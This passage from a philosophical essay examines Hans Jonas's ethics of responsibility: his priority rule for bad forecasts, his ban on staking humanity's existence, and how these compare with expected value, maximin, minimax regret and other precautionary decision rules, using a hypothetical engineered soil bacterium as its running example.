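Jonas's second argument responds to the objection that people can go ahead and correct mistakes as they appear. He argues that developments started for a short-term purpose tend to gain their own momentum and go beyond what anyone planned, with each accomplished fact shaping the next decision. We are free to take the first step, he writes, but at the second and all later ones we are slaves. People therefore have less time to make corrections, and corrections become harder the longer they wait.

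Ordinary causes can explain this. Theis lists the forces that Jonas sees behind modern technology, among them competition, population growth, the vision of an ever better life, and the exercise of power. A firm that stops developing its technology while others continue loses its customers to them. A town that built its suburbs for the car in 1960 can't easily go back to trams in 1990, even if nobody ever decided to give up trams for good. Lopes (2025), writing on Jonas and technological determinism (the view that technology develops by its own logic and changes society as it does), describes technology as having become a compulsive human activity.

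Taken literally, the claim about slavery is false, because people have abandoned or reversed several technologies. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to phase them out, and they largely did. Airlines gave up supersonic passenger flights in 2003.

A defender of Jonas can point out that ending a practice doesn't undo its effects. Chlorofluorocarbons stay in the atmosphere for decades, and the ozone layer is still recovering almost forty years after the Montreal Protocol. Ending a practice can also be very slow. Public health researchers warned against leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. Supersonic flight and chlorofluorocarbons were probably easier to give up because few people depended on the first and industry could find substitutes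 for the second.

Momentum is a matter of degree, and people can often estimate it beforehand. A drug that patients have to take every morning has little, because doctors can stop prescribing it. A living organism that spreads by itself has much more, because legislation can't stop it from spreading. Jonas's argument gives people more reason to heed bad forecasts the harder correction would be, and almost none where correction would be easy.

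David Collingridge described much the same difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know its effects. By the time they do, it has become entrenched. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct later, whereas Jonas recommends acting on the bad forecast at the beginning. When nobody can make a technology correctable, the two recommendations lead to much the same decision. In other cases, Collingridge's advice gives up fewer benefits.

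Jonas's call to watch over beginnings also doesn't help much with technologies that are already old, such as burning coal. Schwarzwald (2024), in *45 Jahre „das Prinzip Verantwortung“*, finds something of a paradox here. Jonas feared that science and technology would move too fast for people to keep up, but in the climate crisis scientists have long been warning while the people with the power to decide have been slow. The priority rule can still apply, since carrying on is also a course of action with good and bad forecasts. But the technology's momentum, which was a reason to heed the warning early, now makes it hard to heed at all.

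### An inheritance too valuable to stake

Jonas calls his third argument less pragmatic than the other two. People stand to lose the result of a long evolution. This result can't be so bad, he says, because it has given people today the ability to judge good and bad (an ability, he adds, that they have ascribed to themselves).

Jonas accepts that people in utter misery may reasonably gamble on any change, like the proletarian who has nothing to lose but his chains. But those who want to redesign humanity are proud of how much they know, and their capacity for this knowledge could only have come from evolution. Jonas argues that if human nature is so poor that they may gamble it away, then their own judgement, which is part of it, is too poor to guide the redesign. If their judgement is good enough for the job, then the nature that produced it is good enough to keep.

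Jonas sees one way out of this argument. A person could say that nothing in nature is sacred, so everything is permitted, and that redesigning humanity is a kind of creative play. Jonas admits that this position is consistent, but he doesn't think it needs discussing, because nobody would hand over their fate to people who openly disclaim responsibility.

From this he concludes that human beings already have enough capacity for truth, for judging values and for freedom. Losing it would be an infinite loss, while any improvement would be a finite gain. A sufficiently evident bad forecast about this capacity therefore outweighs an equally evident good one, which concerns something of lower order. When critics call this pessimism, Jonas replies that the real pessimists are those who think so little of what exists that they would take any risk to improve it.

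The dilemma is weaker than it looks. Evolution also left people with cystic fibrosis, failing eyesight and a readiness to hate strangers. A faculty can be good enough to discover its own faults without being so good that nobody should change it. People used imperfect eyes to grind the lenses that corrected them, and psychologists use human judgement to catalogue its regular mistakes. Someone can want to eliminate a hereditary disease without thinking human nature worthless or being much of a pessimist.

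Evolution is also a doubtful guarantee of good judgement, because natural selection favours survival and reproduction, not truth about values. Jonas knew this, and Dinneen cites his warning in *The Phenomenon of Life* that evolutionary thinking can reduce reason to a "means among means", judged by how well it serves survival. The third argument therefore works mainly against opponents who already trust their own judgement, though this includes nearly everyone who argues for a redesign.

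Jonas can accept most of the cases that the objection names. He allows improvement, but places it in "peripheral zones", where it must yield to the duty to preserve the core. A cure for cystic fibrosis doesn't change people's capacity for truth, value and freedom. But he denies that this capacity gives anyone the authority to disfigure or endanger it. Germany's constitution similarly lets parliament amend most articles, but not the principles of human dignity and democracy, from which parliament's own authority comes.

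The harder case is a change that would improve the core, such as a genetic treatment that promised to make people more able to take responsibility but carried some danger of the opposite result. The gain and the loss would both concern the same capacity, so Jonas could no longer set a finite gain against an infinite loss. His best answer is that people already have enough of this capacity, so gaining more would add much less than losing it would take away. Most people would accept this reasoning about their eyesight, but someone who thinks slightly better judgement might prevent a nuclear war would probably not accept it about judgement.

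Of the three arguments, only this one could support the strict reading, because it treats the loss as infinite. If the loss is infinite, no finite amount of evidence or benefit can make up for a chance of it. But the same would then be true of wildly improbable dangers, and it would hardly matter whether they were well founded. Jonas insists that the dangers be serious and sufficiently founded, which suggests that he didn't want to go that far.

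### A bacterium that nobody can recall

Suppose a company has engineered a soil bacterium that lives on the roots of wheat, rice and maize and turns nitrogen from the air into fertiliser. Poor farmers who can't afford fertiliser would harvest far more. The bacterium spreads from field to field by itself, which makes it cheap but means nobody could recall it.

A government asks twelve soil scientists what will happen. In the good forecast, the bacterium stays on crop roots because it survives poorly elsewhere. In the bad one, it passes its new genes to bacteria on wild plants. Over a century, forests, grassland and rivers receive far more nitrogen than they can absorb, algae use up the oxygen along the coasts, and harvests and fisheries collapse on every continent for longer than civilisation could survive. The harm in the second forecast is large enough for the priority rule to apply. What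 the government should do under the rule depends on what the scientists know.

| What the scientists have | Strict reading | Weak reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trials point both ways, and the twelve split six to six | Don't release | Don't release |
| Trials in forty soils go well in all but one, where the genes moved. Ten expect no harm, and two can trace a path from that soil to disaster | Don't release | The rule no longer decides, and the government weighs benefits and dangers in the ordinary way |
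| Two critics predict disaster but can't say how it would happen | The rule doesn't apply | The rule doesn't apply |
| Engineers make the bacterium depend on a nutrient that farmers must spray each spring | Don't release if someone can show how it might escape this dependence | Release can go ahead if the evidence for the dependence is clearly better |

The readings give different answers when the evidence favours the company but doesn't settle the matter. On the strict reading, two competent scientists who can describe a path to disaster can stop the project, whatever the other ten have found. Almost any intervention on this scale will have some such path. Jonas accepts that this could mean great losses, since he wants people to avoid apocalyptic prospects even if they must give up their highest hopes. But he has much less to say to farmers who are hoping for enough to eat, not for paradise.

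People who can influence the evidence can exploit the weak reading, because it lets the evidence count. The company pays for the trials, chooses the forty soils and might not look hard for a soil where harm occurs. This is close to what Jonas feared when he wrote that interested parties would pick the most favourable forecast. A government could guard against this by counting only trials that would have detected the harm and were run by people who don't profit from the release. With that safeguard, the weak reading seems more defensible than the strong one, at least to someone not already convinced by the ban on staking humanity.

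Requiring the annual nutrient is probably the best advice here, and it comes more from the argument about momentum than from the rule itself. If the bacterium dies within a season without the spray, a mistake would ruin some harvests and perhaps some rivers, but the government could then stop. The scientists would still have to find out whether the bacterium could evolve to survive without the nutrient.

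The priority rule is harder to apply if fertiliser production is also failing around the world, and several of the scientists think that without the bacterium, famine and war could cause a collapse just as final. The rule ranks a good and a bad forecast about the same course of action, so it gives no guidance when releasing the bacterium and refusing to release it both have a founded bad prognosis. On the strict reading, the government would have to treat both disasters as certain and would have no permissible choice left, while on the weak reading it could still ask which forecast has better support. Jonas discusses such emergencies only when he asks what people may stake to avert an evil, as opposed to what they may stake to bring about an improvement.

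## The ban on staking the existence of humanity

The odds of missing a target, the momentum of technology and the worth of what evolution has left us support the priority rule only up to a point. They do not explain why the rule should hold even when the odds are good, or what to do when every course might end in disaster. Jonas addresses these questions in the third part of his chapter, where he asks what people may stake when they act. His answer, the wager ban, is that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never become "a stake in the hazards of action". The Claremont Review of Books quotes this English wording in its review of the book.

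### From ordinary gambles to the ban

In outline, Jonas argues:

1. Everyone who acts gambles with other people's interests to some degree.
2. This is tolerable within limits, because otherwise nobody could act at all.
3. Staking the whole of other people's interests, above all their lives, needs a special justification.
4. The hope of improving things never supplies that justification, though the aim of averting a supreme evil sometimes may.
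5. Even that aim can't justify staking all of humanity, because humanity has no right to suicide.
6. So nobody may ever stake the existence or essence of humanity as a whole.

Jonas starts from the rule that you may not bet what doesn't belong to you. Taken strictly, it would forbid almost everything, because human affairs are so entangled that nobody can act without affecting other people's interests. A baker who borrows money to open a second shop also stakes the jobs of the people who work in the first. Some guilt therefore goes with every action, including guilt that the person could foresee. Jonas quotes Goethe's remark that whoever acts is always without conscience. He thinks people have to judge case by case how much of this guilt they may accept. At this level he excludes only frivolity, such as staking something important for a trifling purpose, so the baker may take out the loan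 but may not bet the week's wages on a horse race.

Jonas adds in a parenthesis that the quietist who does nothing is also acting. This is easy to miss, because nearly all his examples are about doing too much. So the ban, like the priority rule, also covers the slowness to act on climate change that troubles Schwarzwald.

The limits are much tighter when the stake is everything another person has, which nobody may risk for his own advantage or even to save his own life. A man dying of kidney failure may not put an unwilling stranger through an operation that could kill her. Jonas explains this partly by disproportion, since the man sets one interest of his own against the whole of someone else's, but a life against a life isn't out of proportion. The better explanation is that the stranger's life isn't his to bet. The card player's rule needs exceptions for small stakes because people couldn't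 live otherwise, but they can live without staking strangers' lives.

### The statesman in an emergency

Sometimes people stake the lives of others for the others' own sake. Hardly anyone, Jonas thinks, would deny a statesman the right to stake his nation's existence for the sake of its future when things have truly come to the worst. In late May 1940, with France collapsing, the British War Cabinet discussed whether to explore peace terms through Italy. Churchill argued for fighting on and got his way, though nobody in the room could rule out a successful German invasion. (The example isn't Jonas's, but it is probably close to what he had in mind. He served in the British army during the war, and the Germans murdered his mother at Auschwitz.)

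Jonas allows a leader to take such a risk only to escape a terrible future, not to reach a splendid one. Churchill would have had no excuse for staking the country in the same way to win a larger empire. Jonas's reason is that people can live without the supreme good but not with the supreme evil. Someone who turns down a chance of paradise can go on living as before, so nothing forces him to bet. Someone facing the supreme evil has no tolerable alternative, so he may be justified in risking everything to save what nobody can give up, and may even have a duty to do so. Jonas doesn't define a supreme evil, but the test of whether people could live with it suggests enslavement or massacre rather than the loss of a province.

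Schwarzwald wants to correct Jonas here. He argues that people can't do without a highest good, because they need one, a climate transition, to prevent the highest evil. But people who cut emissions to prevent the slow extinction of genuine human life are trying to avert an evil, whatever else they gain by it, so Jonas's exception already covers them.

Jonas allows a statesman to risk the existence of his nation but not that of humanity, for two reasons. A leader who loses his city or nation knows that human beings and a living world will remain, and Jonas thinks that only this makes so great a risk defensible. The leader can also, ideally, count on the agreement of the people for whom he decides, but nobody could count on future humanity's agreement to its own non-existence or degradation. So a statesman may not use a means that could destroy mankind, even to save his own nation.

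Physicists faced this limit in 1942, when some of those planning the atomic bomb wondered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who directed part of the project, later recalled thinking it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Calculations soon convinced the physicists that the atmosphere wouldn't burn, and the work went on. Compton drew the line where Jonas does, since the threat of a Nazi victory could justify staking armies, cities and perhaps a whole country, but not all of humanity.

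The appeal to the nation's agreement is the weaker of Jonas's two reasons. War kills infants and dissenters who never agreed to it, and foreigners whom the statesman doesn't represent. Jonas concedes some of this with the word "ideally". He could drop the appeal and rely on the fact that humanity outlasts any one nation, if he can show why humanity's survival matters.

### Improvement and rescue

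To apply this argument to technology, Jonas adds that technology serves to improve on what people have already achieved, with an earthly paradise as its most ambitious goal, rather than to save what exists or remove what people can't bear. Declining these improvements means giving up only a surplus, while accepting them may endanger something unconditional. Technologists therefore can't use the statesman's excuse.

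This is wrong as a general description of technology. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that wheat-eating nations would run short of food within a few decades unless chemists learned to fix nitrogen from the air. By 1913 Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch had made nitrogen fixation an industrial process, and a large part of humanity now lives on crops that depend on it. Whether a project counts as improvement or rescue also depends on who receives it. Cheap fertiliser adds a little to a good harvest in Denmark, but in a famine it keeps people alive.

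The distinction between improvement and rescue matters when someone stakes all the interests of some people. A doctor may try a dangerous drug on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, but not on one who would merely recover a little sooner. When the stake is humanity as a whole, rescuing some people does not justify the risk either. Jonas's ban therefore applies equally to technologists who want to build a paradise and to those who want to feed the hungry.

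The ban is harder to apply when humanity itself needs rescuing. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid large enough to end human life, with a one-in-three chance of hitting the Earth. Engineers could try to push it aside, but a failed push might steer it into the Earth. Both doing nothing and pushing the asteroid would stake humanity's existence, so the ban, read literally, forbids both. Jonas can't recommend doing nothing as the innocent choice, because he counts inaction as action.

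Jonas's comparison with medicine suggests how to choose when every course endangers humanity. For humanity, he says, imperfect palliatives are better than a promising radical cure that may kill the patient, though this needn't hold for every individual patient. But if nothing milder will keep the patient alive, the reason for refusing the radical cure disappears. The ban is then reduced to a duty to choose whatever gives humanity the best chance of surviving. People would have to compare probabilities, which Jonas hoped they wouldn't need to do, but only between courses that all endanger humanity. They still couldn't trade a danger to humanity for an ordinary benefit.

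### Descartes' doubt and Pascal's wager

Jonas explains his rule by comparing it with two seventeenth-century ways of dealing with doubt. *Prudential Versus Probative Arguments for Religious Faith* (2017) treats both as responses to the scepticism Montaigne expressed, and judges Pascal's more successful.

Descartes applied his rule of treating the doubtful as false in the *Meditations* (1641). He set aside everything he had learned from his senses because they had sometimes deceived him. He might be dreaming, and a powerful deceiver might be misleading him even about arithmetic. He could still be sure that he existed as long as he was thinking. Nobody suffers if a philosopher rejects some true beliefs in private meditation. But a government that treats every doubtful danger as false may do great harm, so Jonas reverses the rule for decisions.

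Descartes himself thought that practical life needed a different rule. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he says that people must often follow doubtful opinions as though they were beyond doubt. He compares this to travellers lost in a forest, who should walk as straight as they can in one direction, even if they picked it by chance. Jonas, however, says which opinion people should follow, namely the forecast of disaster.

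Blaise Pascal's question was closer to Jonas's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, Pascal conceded that we do not know whether God exists and looked for prudential reasons to believe, meaning reasons to think that belief is the best bet. As Jonas retells the wager, people choose between the brief pleasures of this life and a possible eternity of bliss or punishment.

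| | There is an eternal life | There is no eternal life |
|---|---|---|
| Live for eternity | Infinite gain | Small loss of passing pleasures |
| Live for the moment | Infinite loss | Small gain of passing pleasures |

If *p* is the probability of an eternal life and *c* is the worth of the pleasures, the expected value of living for eternity is

*p* × ∞ − (1 − *p*) × *c* = ∞

for any *p* above zero. The bettor doesn't need to know the probability, only that there is one. Jonas similarly asks people to act on a possibility, without knowing how probable it is, because so much depends on it. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, accordingly describes Jonas's rule as a bet too.

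Jonas nevertheless thinks that Pascal's bet is a bad one. Pascal counts earthly life as something small. But if there is no eternity, the only alternative to this life is nothing at all, and compared with nothing even a brief life is infinitely much. Someone who sacrifices it for a mere possibility could therefore lose infinitely too. To justify the sacrifice, he would need actual faith in eternity, and then he would no longer be betting. (A follower of Pascal could reply that believers give up some pleasures, not their lives. Jonas seems to be thinking of a much larger sacrifice than getting up early on Sundays.)

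Jonas says that this objection doesn't affect his own rule, which forbids people to gamble everything when one possible result is nothing. Anyone who obeys the rule gives up an improvement and keeps what exists. The rule also imposes a duty to choose being over nothing, and doesn't appeal to calculations of gain.

Other objections to Pascal are more awkward for Jonas. Rendall reports Alan Hájek's point that someone who ignores the wager and goes for a hamburger still has a small chance of becoming a believer. His expected value is therefore also infinite, so the calculation no longer favours wagering. Another objection is that a jealous rival god might reserve a special hell for people who backed the wrong god. Similarly, cutting emissions could conceivably cause a depression, which could lead to militarist governments and then nuclear war. If extinction is an infinite loss and every possibility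 counts, people face an infinite danger whether or not they cut emissions.

Rendall's solution is to treat extinction as an enormous but finite loss, so that probabilities matter again. Jonas could hardly accept this, because a large enough gain at good enough odds could outweigh a finite loss. Jonas's requirement that dangers be well founded helps, since nobody has a well-founded account of how solar panels lead to nuclear war. But it means people have to judge how well founded a danger is before they can let the size of the loss decide what to do.

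### A certain rule for uncertain cases

Jonas holds that ethics needs a principle for dealing with uncertain forecasts that is not itself uncertain. Many rules work this way. When a patient is bleeding heavily and there is no time to find out their blood group, a doctor knows to give group O red cells. Her rule is for cases where she doesn't know the group, so not knowing it doesn't make the rule less certain.

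The ban on staking humanity's existence contains no forecast, so a better forecast can't refute it. Jonas assumes that people are responsible for the future. On that assumption, he calls the ban an unconditional duty rather than moral common sense, and caution becomes the core of moral action. He admits that he has so far taken this responsibility for granted.

The comparison with the doctor also shows how much depends on this assumption. Her rule is certain because doctors have given group O cells to many patients and seen what happened. Nobody can test the wager ban that way. Even if the ban is certain, a government could have little idea whether a new technology falls under it.

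### Whether future people could agree

Future people can neither consent to nor refuse the risks we take with their world. Doctors ask what an unconscious patient would probably want, and we could ask the same about the people of 2300. They might well want us to accept a tiny danger to humanity in return for a world without malaria, just as people now accept a small chance of dying when they drive to the seaside. If that guess is reasonable, the lack of actual consent doesn't rule out every gamble.

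If a gamble risked human extinction, the approval of later generations would be poor evidence that it had been a good one. They would exist only if it had gone well, and they would be just as pleased if the gamble had been reckless.

If humanity lost its essence, people would still exist, but, like the contented people of 2300, they might not know what they had lost. Jonas writes that if our successors were content with a life without human dignity, "the absence of protest would then itself be the gravest accusation" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books). He gives their wishes little authority because we may have produced those wishes ourselves.

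So consent matters less to Jonas's argument than it first appears. He calls it nearly incredible that future humanity might agree to its own end, and says we would have to reject its agreement anyway. In the next part of the chapter, he adds that only what exists can make claims, so people who don't yet exist have no right to come into existence. Their rights could give us a reason not to leave them a ruined world, but no reason to make sure that anyone will be there to live in it.

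### A generation that chooses to be the last

People climb dangerous mountains, and some refuse treatment that would keep them alive. If one person may risk or end his own life, it isn't obvious why a whole generation may not do the same. The case for allowing this is strongest if everyone alive freely decides not to have children and the last people die peacefully in old age. They haven't staked anyone's life against his will, and nobody is left to suffer.

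Jonas replies that an individual's duty to go on living is conditional, whereas humanity's duty to exist is not. One can talk about an individual's right to suicide, but not about humanity's. He doesn't conclude that every person has to have children, because people have this duty together, much as any nurse on a ward may take a particular day off as long as the others don't all take it off too.

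The comparison with the nurses is limited. Nurses have to cover for one another because there are patients, but a generation without children leaves no one in need, so Jonas can't derive its duty from anybody's need. He recalls that in the Hitler years he often heard emigrant couples say that one shouldn't bring children into such a world. He thinks this reasoning makes the desirability of a future humanity depend on the conditions it would live in. He argues instead that people have to secure the conditions for humanity because there must be a humanity. This would be a harsh judgement on those couples, since humanity was never going to die out because they had no children. It is fairer as an objection to a principle that everyone might follow.

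The ban on staking humanity depends on the premise that humanity ought to exist. Jonas defends this premise with his philosophy of nature, in which beings with purposes assert existence against nothingness, as the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* explains.

### When existence and essence conflict

The ban protects both humanity's existence and its essence, and Jonas doesn't expect the two to conflict much. He says the dangers to a genuinely human life are generally the ones that threaten life itself when they grow larger, so people who prevent the first kind of danger also prevent the second. That may be true of pollution, but it isn't true of the contented world of 2300, and during the Cold War many people thought that protecting humanity's existence meant endangering its essence.

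Karl Jaspers described this choice in his 1958 book on the atom bomb and the future of mankind. He saw the bomb as a threat to existence and totalitarian rule as a threat to an existence worth living. That same year, Bertrand Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook argued about the choice in the magazine *The New Leader*. Russell preferred communist domination to nuclear war if those were the only alternatives. Hook answered that survival did not justify every sacrifice, and that the West's readiness to fight made both war and surrender less likely. Eighty years after Hiroshima, the sociologist Hans Joas returned to the possible extinction of humanity in *Frieden oder Freiheit?* ("Peace or Freedom?").

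Taken literally, the ban rules out both Russell's and Hook's positions. People who keep the weapons stake humanity's existence, and if Hook was right about communism, people who give them up stake its essence. But Jonas says we are responsible first for there being a future humanity, and only then for what it is like. This ranking favours Russell, and it can be defended without metaphysics, because oppressed people can later free themselves but dead people can't. Russell himself argued that tyrannies soften. He thought Genghis Khan was as bad as Stalin, but that Genghis's grandson Kublai ruled over a flourishing culture.

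The ranking can't hold in every case. According to an essay in Philosophy World Democracy, Jonas wants humanity to continue so that responsibility doesn't disappear from the world. People who had permanently lost the capacity for responsibility would not serve that purpose. A loss of essence must therefore be worse if people can't recover from it. On this view, Soviet rule never destroyed anyone's humanity in Jonas's sense. It punished people such as the physicist Andrei Sakharov for acting responsibly, which they could do only because they still had that capacity. But for Jonas, submitting to a regime that could engineer this capacity out of all its subjects should be no better than extinction.

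Jonas's ban clearly rules out starting an all-out nuclear war, even to escape conquest, because the war could destroy mankind. Deterrence is harder to judge, since governments say they keep nuclear weapons to prevent their use. If they are right, disarming unilaterally might make war more likely, so both keeping the weapons and giving them up would stake humanity's existence. A statesman who accepted the ban would then have to look for a less dangerous third policy, such as negotiated reductions, and in the meantime choose whichever of the two made the destruction of humanity less likely.

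Including humanity's essence also makes the ban much broader. Rendall warns that it could lead to the same paralysis as Pascal's wager, depending on what people take the essence of man to be, and notes that Jonas counted nuclear reactors among the apocalyptic threats. Rendall would restrict the ban to a few truly apocalyptic risks, such as runaway climate change and thermonuclear war. Jonas's theory allows a similar restriction if a loss of essence means that humanity as a whole permanently loses the capacity for responsibility. The drugs for schoolchildren that worried Jonas in 1972 would then usually fall outside the ban. Parents and teachers could still object to them, but for the ordinary reason that they harm the children who take them.

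## Comparison with expected value, maximin and precautionary principles

A government that follows Jonas will sometimes give up a large benefit because of a danger it thinks improbable. Philosophers, economists and regulators have developed other rules for choosing under uncertainty, and several sound much like his. Applying the rules to a single decision is the easiest way to see that they don't all lead to the same choice.

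### The bacterium under five rules

The soil bacterium in the earlier example turns nitrogen from the air into fertiliser, but nobody could recall it once it was released. Suppose villages could also make fertiliser in small solar-powered plants. These would produce less than the bacterium and cost money to build, but people could switch them off. The government can release the bacterium, ban it and leave farming as it is, or ban it and build the plants.

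The result depends on which of three states the world is in. In the *harmless* state, the bacterium would stay on crop roots, and the extra nitrogen would produce much more food. In the *dry* state, it would also stay there, but the extra nitrogen would hardly help because the fields are short of water. In the *escape* state, its genes would spread to wild plants and civilisation would collapse permanently. The numbers are invented and give the value of each outcome compared with leaving farming as it is.

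| Option | Harmless | Dry | Escape | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the bacterium | 100 | 10 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,060 |
| Ban it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Ban it and build the plants | 60 | −20 | 60 | −20 | 40 |

Someone who wants the highest expected value, the sum of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, needs the probabilities first. Suppose officials put the harmless state at 70 per cent, the dry state at 29.9 per cent and escape at 0.1 per cent. Releasing the bacterium is then worth

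0.7 × 100 + 0.299 × 10 − 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ 63.

Building the plants is worth about 36, less than releasing the bacterium, so the officials should release it. But if the chance of escape is 1 per cent and the chance of the dry state is 29 per cent, releasing is worth about −27 and building the plants about 37. The two options are equal when the chance of escape is about one in 270, so scientists who can't tell whether it is one in a hundred or one in a thousand can't use expected value to advise the government. Jonas would also object to the figure of −10,000, because it implies that a hundred successes worth 100 each would make up for the end of civilisation.

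A government that follows maximin compares only the worst outcome of each option. It bans the bacterium and builds nothing, because 0 is better than −20. It gives up a probable gain of 60 to avoid any risk of wasting the money spent on the plants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a simpler example, in which one option yields 7 or 6 and the other 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first option, even if there is only a 1 per cent chance of the case in which it does better. However, people who use maximin only have to rank the outcomes, without deciding how much worse one is than another.

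*Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given state is the difference between what people get from it and the most they could have got in that state. If the government simply bans the bacterium and the world is in the harmless state, the regret is 100. If it builds the plants, the regret is never more than 40, so it builds them.

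Under Jonas's wager ban, the government may not release the bacterium, because doing so would stake humanity as a whole. The ban leaves open whether to build the plants. Since neither remaining option endangers humanity, officials can weigh them in the ordinary way, and they should build the plants unless they think the dry state is more than 75% likely.

Under the strict reading of the priority rule, the government decides as though escape were certain. Taken literally, this means comparing the options only in the escape column, where the plants are best. Under the weak reading, the government does the same as long as the evidence for the good and bad forecasts is about equal. If the evidence clearly favours the good forecast, the government returns to ordinary weighing and may release the bacterium.

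Jonas's rules are similar in spirit to maximin but not quite the same. A government that follows maximin is as strict about losing 20 as about losing 10,000, whereas Jonas is strict only about losing humanity's existence or essence. He would see no reason to leave farmers hungry for fear of wasting money on fertiliser plants.

People who agree that they should be careful can still disagree about what that means. In a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst result is −17 with the chemical and −12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. But the largest regret, meaning the shortfall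 from the best result possible in the circumstances, is 5 with the chemical and 7 without it, so minimax regret favours adding it.

Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, and he prefers maximin. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it accounts for forgone benefits. Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that a principle meant to guide policy can't consist of two contradictory rules.

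### When maximin is reasonable

The American philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not, and argued that they would want to make the worst position as good as possible. He didn't recommend maximin for every decision, though. He thought it made sense under three conditions, to which Stephen Gardiner added a fourth in *A core precautionary principle* (2006):

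1. People can't estimate the probabilities, or can do so only very unreliably.
2. They care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin excludes could have results that they can't accept.
4. The outcomes they fear are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is a family that insures its house, giving up a premium it can easily afford to avoid a loss it couldn't bear. He thinks climate change may meet the conditions too, and that much of the dispute over climate policy is about whether it does.

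Jonas only partly meets the condition about probabilities. He holds that nobody can reliably predict the distant effects of a new technology, but he also argues that large untried ventures are more likely to go wrong than right, which is an estimate of probability. He also wants the wager ban to hold even when the odds are known to be good, and Rawls and Gardiner would not recommend maximin in that situation.

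Jonas differs most from Gardiner on the value of the gains. He says that people who turn down an improvement give up only a surplus. Someone who already lives well may accept that about engineered contentment, but the farmers waiting for the bacterium care a great deal about what they would gain. Gardiner's principle applies only when people care little about the gains, so it would not cover the farmers, and the government would need another way to decide. Jonas's ban would apply regardless of their hunger. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads Gardiner's condition in a way that brings Gardiner closer to Jonas. On his reading, people may value the gains highly, as long as the worst outcome is so bad that no gain could outweigh it.

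The loss of humanity is clearly an outcome that nobody can accept. But Rawls also requires the guaranteed minimum to be good enough to live with, and Jonas says much less about that. Jonas's demand that dangers be "serious and sufficiently founded" serves roughly the same purpose as Gardiner's fourth condition, realism, though neither includes a precise test.

Steel thinks that the conditions make Gardiner's principle almost trivial, since hardly anyone needs a special rule to take a precaution that requires almost no sacrifice and certainly prevents a catastrophe. If the bacterium were worth only 1 in the harmless and dry states, farmers would lose almost nothing from a ban, and someone who maximised expected value would also refuse to release it unless the chance of escape was below about one in ten thousand. Steel adds that such easy cases don't show what to do when precaution requires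 a large sacrifice. Jonas's ban isn't trivial in this way because it applies to those harder cases too, but he therefore has to justify much larger sacrifices.

Greg Bognar argues that Gardiner's principle is redundant, because treating all the states as equally probable and maximising expected value gives the same results. In the bacterium table this makes releasing worth about −3,297 and building the plants about 33. But the result depends on how one divides the states. Splitting the harmless state into a thousand variants that differ only in detail lowers the probability assigned to escape to about one in a thousand, and releasing becomes the best choice. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating real uncertainty as though the odds were known, as in a casino. Jonas makes much the same complaint about long-range forecasts.

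### How much more weight

Jonas says the prophecy of doom deserves greater heed, but he doesn't say how much greater, as Turner and Hartzell (2004) complain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. One possible answer is to give more weight to evidence of danger than to equally good evidence of safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this version of precaution may go back to Jonas. John Harris and Søren Holm object that systematically discounting one kind of evidence distorts people's beliefs, which can do more harm than good in the long run.

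Jonas's rule is about how to make decisions, so it avoids this objection, which has force against rules about what to believe. If anything, an official who follows the rule will decide better if her scientific advisers assess the good and bad forecasts equally fairly and leave the caution to her.

The philosopher and decision theorist Lara Buchak offers a more exact way to give bad outcomes extra weight. People are often cautious in this way. Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, asks whether readers would rather lose $20 for certain or take a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble has a slightly smaller expected loss, $19.80, but most people would pay the $20.

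Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, allows for this by starting from the worst outcome and adding the improvements one at a time. To get the ordinary expected value, you multiply each improvement by the probability of getting at least that much. A cautious person can multiply it by something smaller, such as the square of the probability. If the chance of escape is one in a thousand, releasing the bacterium is then worth

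−10,000 + 0.999² × 10,010 + 0.7² × 90 ≈ 34.

The plants are worth about 19 by the same method. The cautious person would still release the bacterium, but by a much smaller margin than the 63 against 36 of the ordinary calculation. She would prefer release only while the chance of escape was below about one in 580, whereas someone who maximised expected value would tolerate up to one in 270. If she gave improvements even less weight, her choices would come close to maximin.

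Buchak thinks that many attitudes to risk are reasonable, so people can't assume that others share theirs. She argues that when we choose for someone whose attitude we don't know, we should take the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Today's decisions about the climate affect future people whose attitudes nobody can know, so she concludes that we should accept large costs to avoid even a fairly small risk of disaster. Unlike Jonas, she also counts the costs of precaution, and she allows a gamble when the benefit is big enough and the odds are good enough.

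This argument gives Jonas's advice some support independent of his metaphysics. It covers less than he wants, though, because it rests on what future people might reasonably prefer, and there will be no future people if humanity dies out. Buchak's method also requires probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for attending to the worst case. One is that people can't put exact probabilities on the scenarios and so assume unfavourable probabilities. The other is that worse scenarios deserve more weight even when the probabilities are known. Jonas relies on both when he derives the priority rule from the weakness of our predictions and the size of the stakes.

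### Precaution in law and Guillaume's contrast

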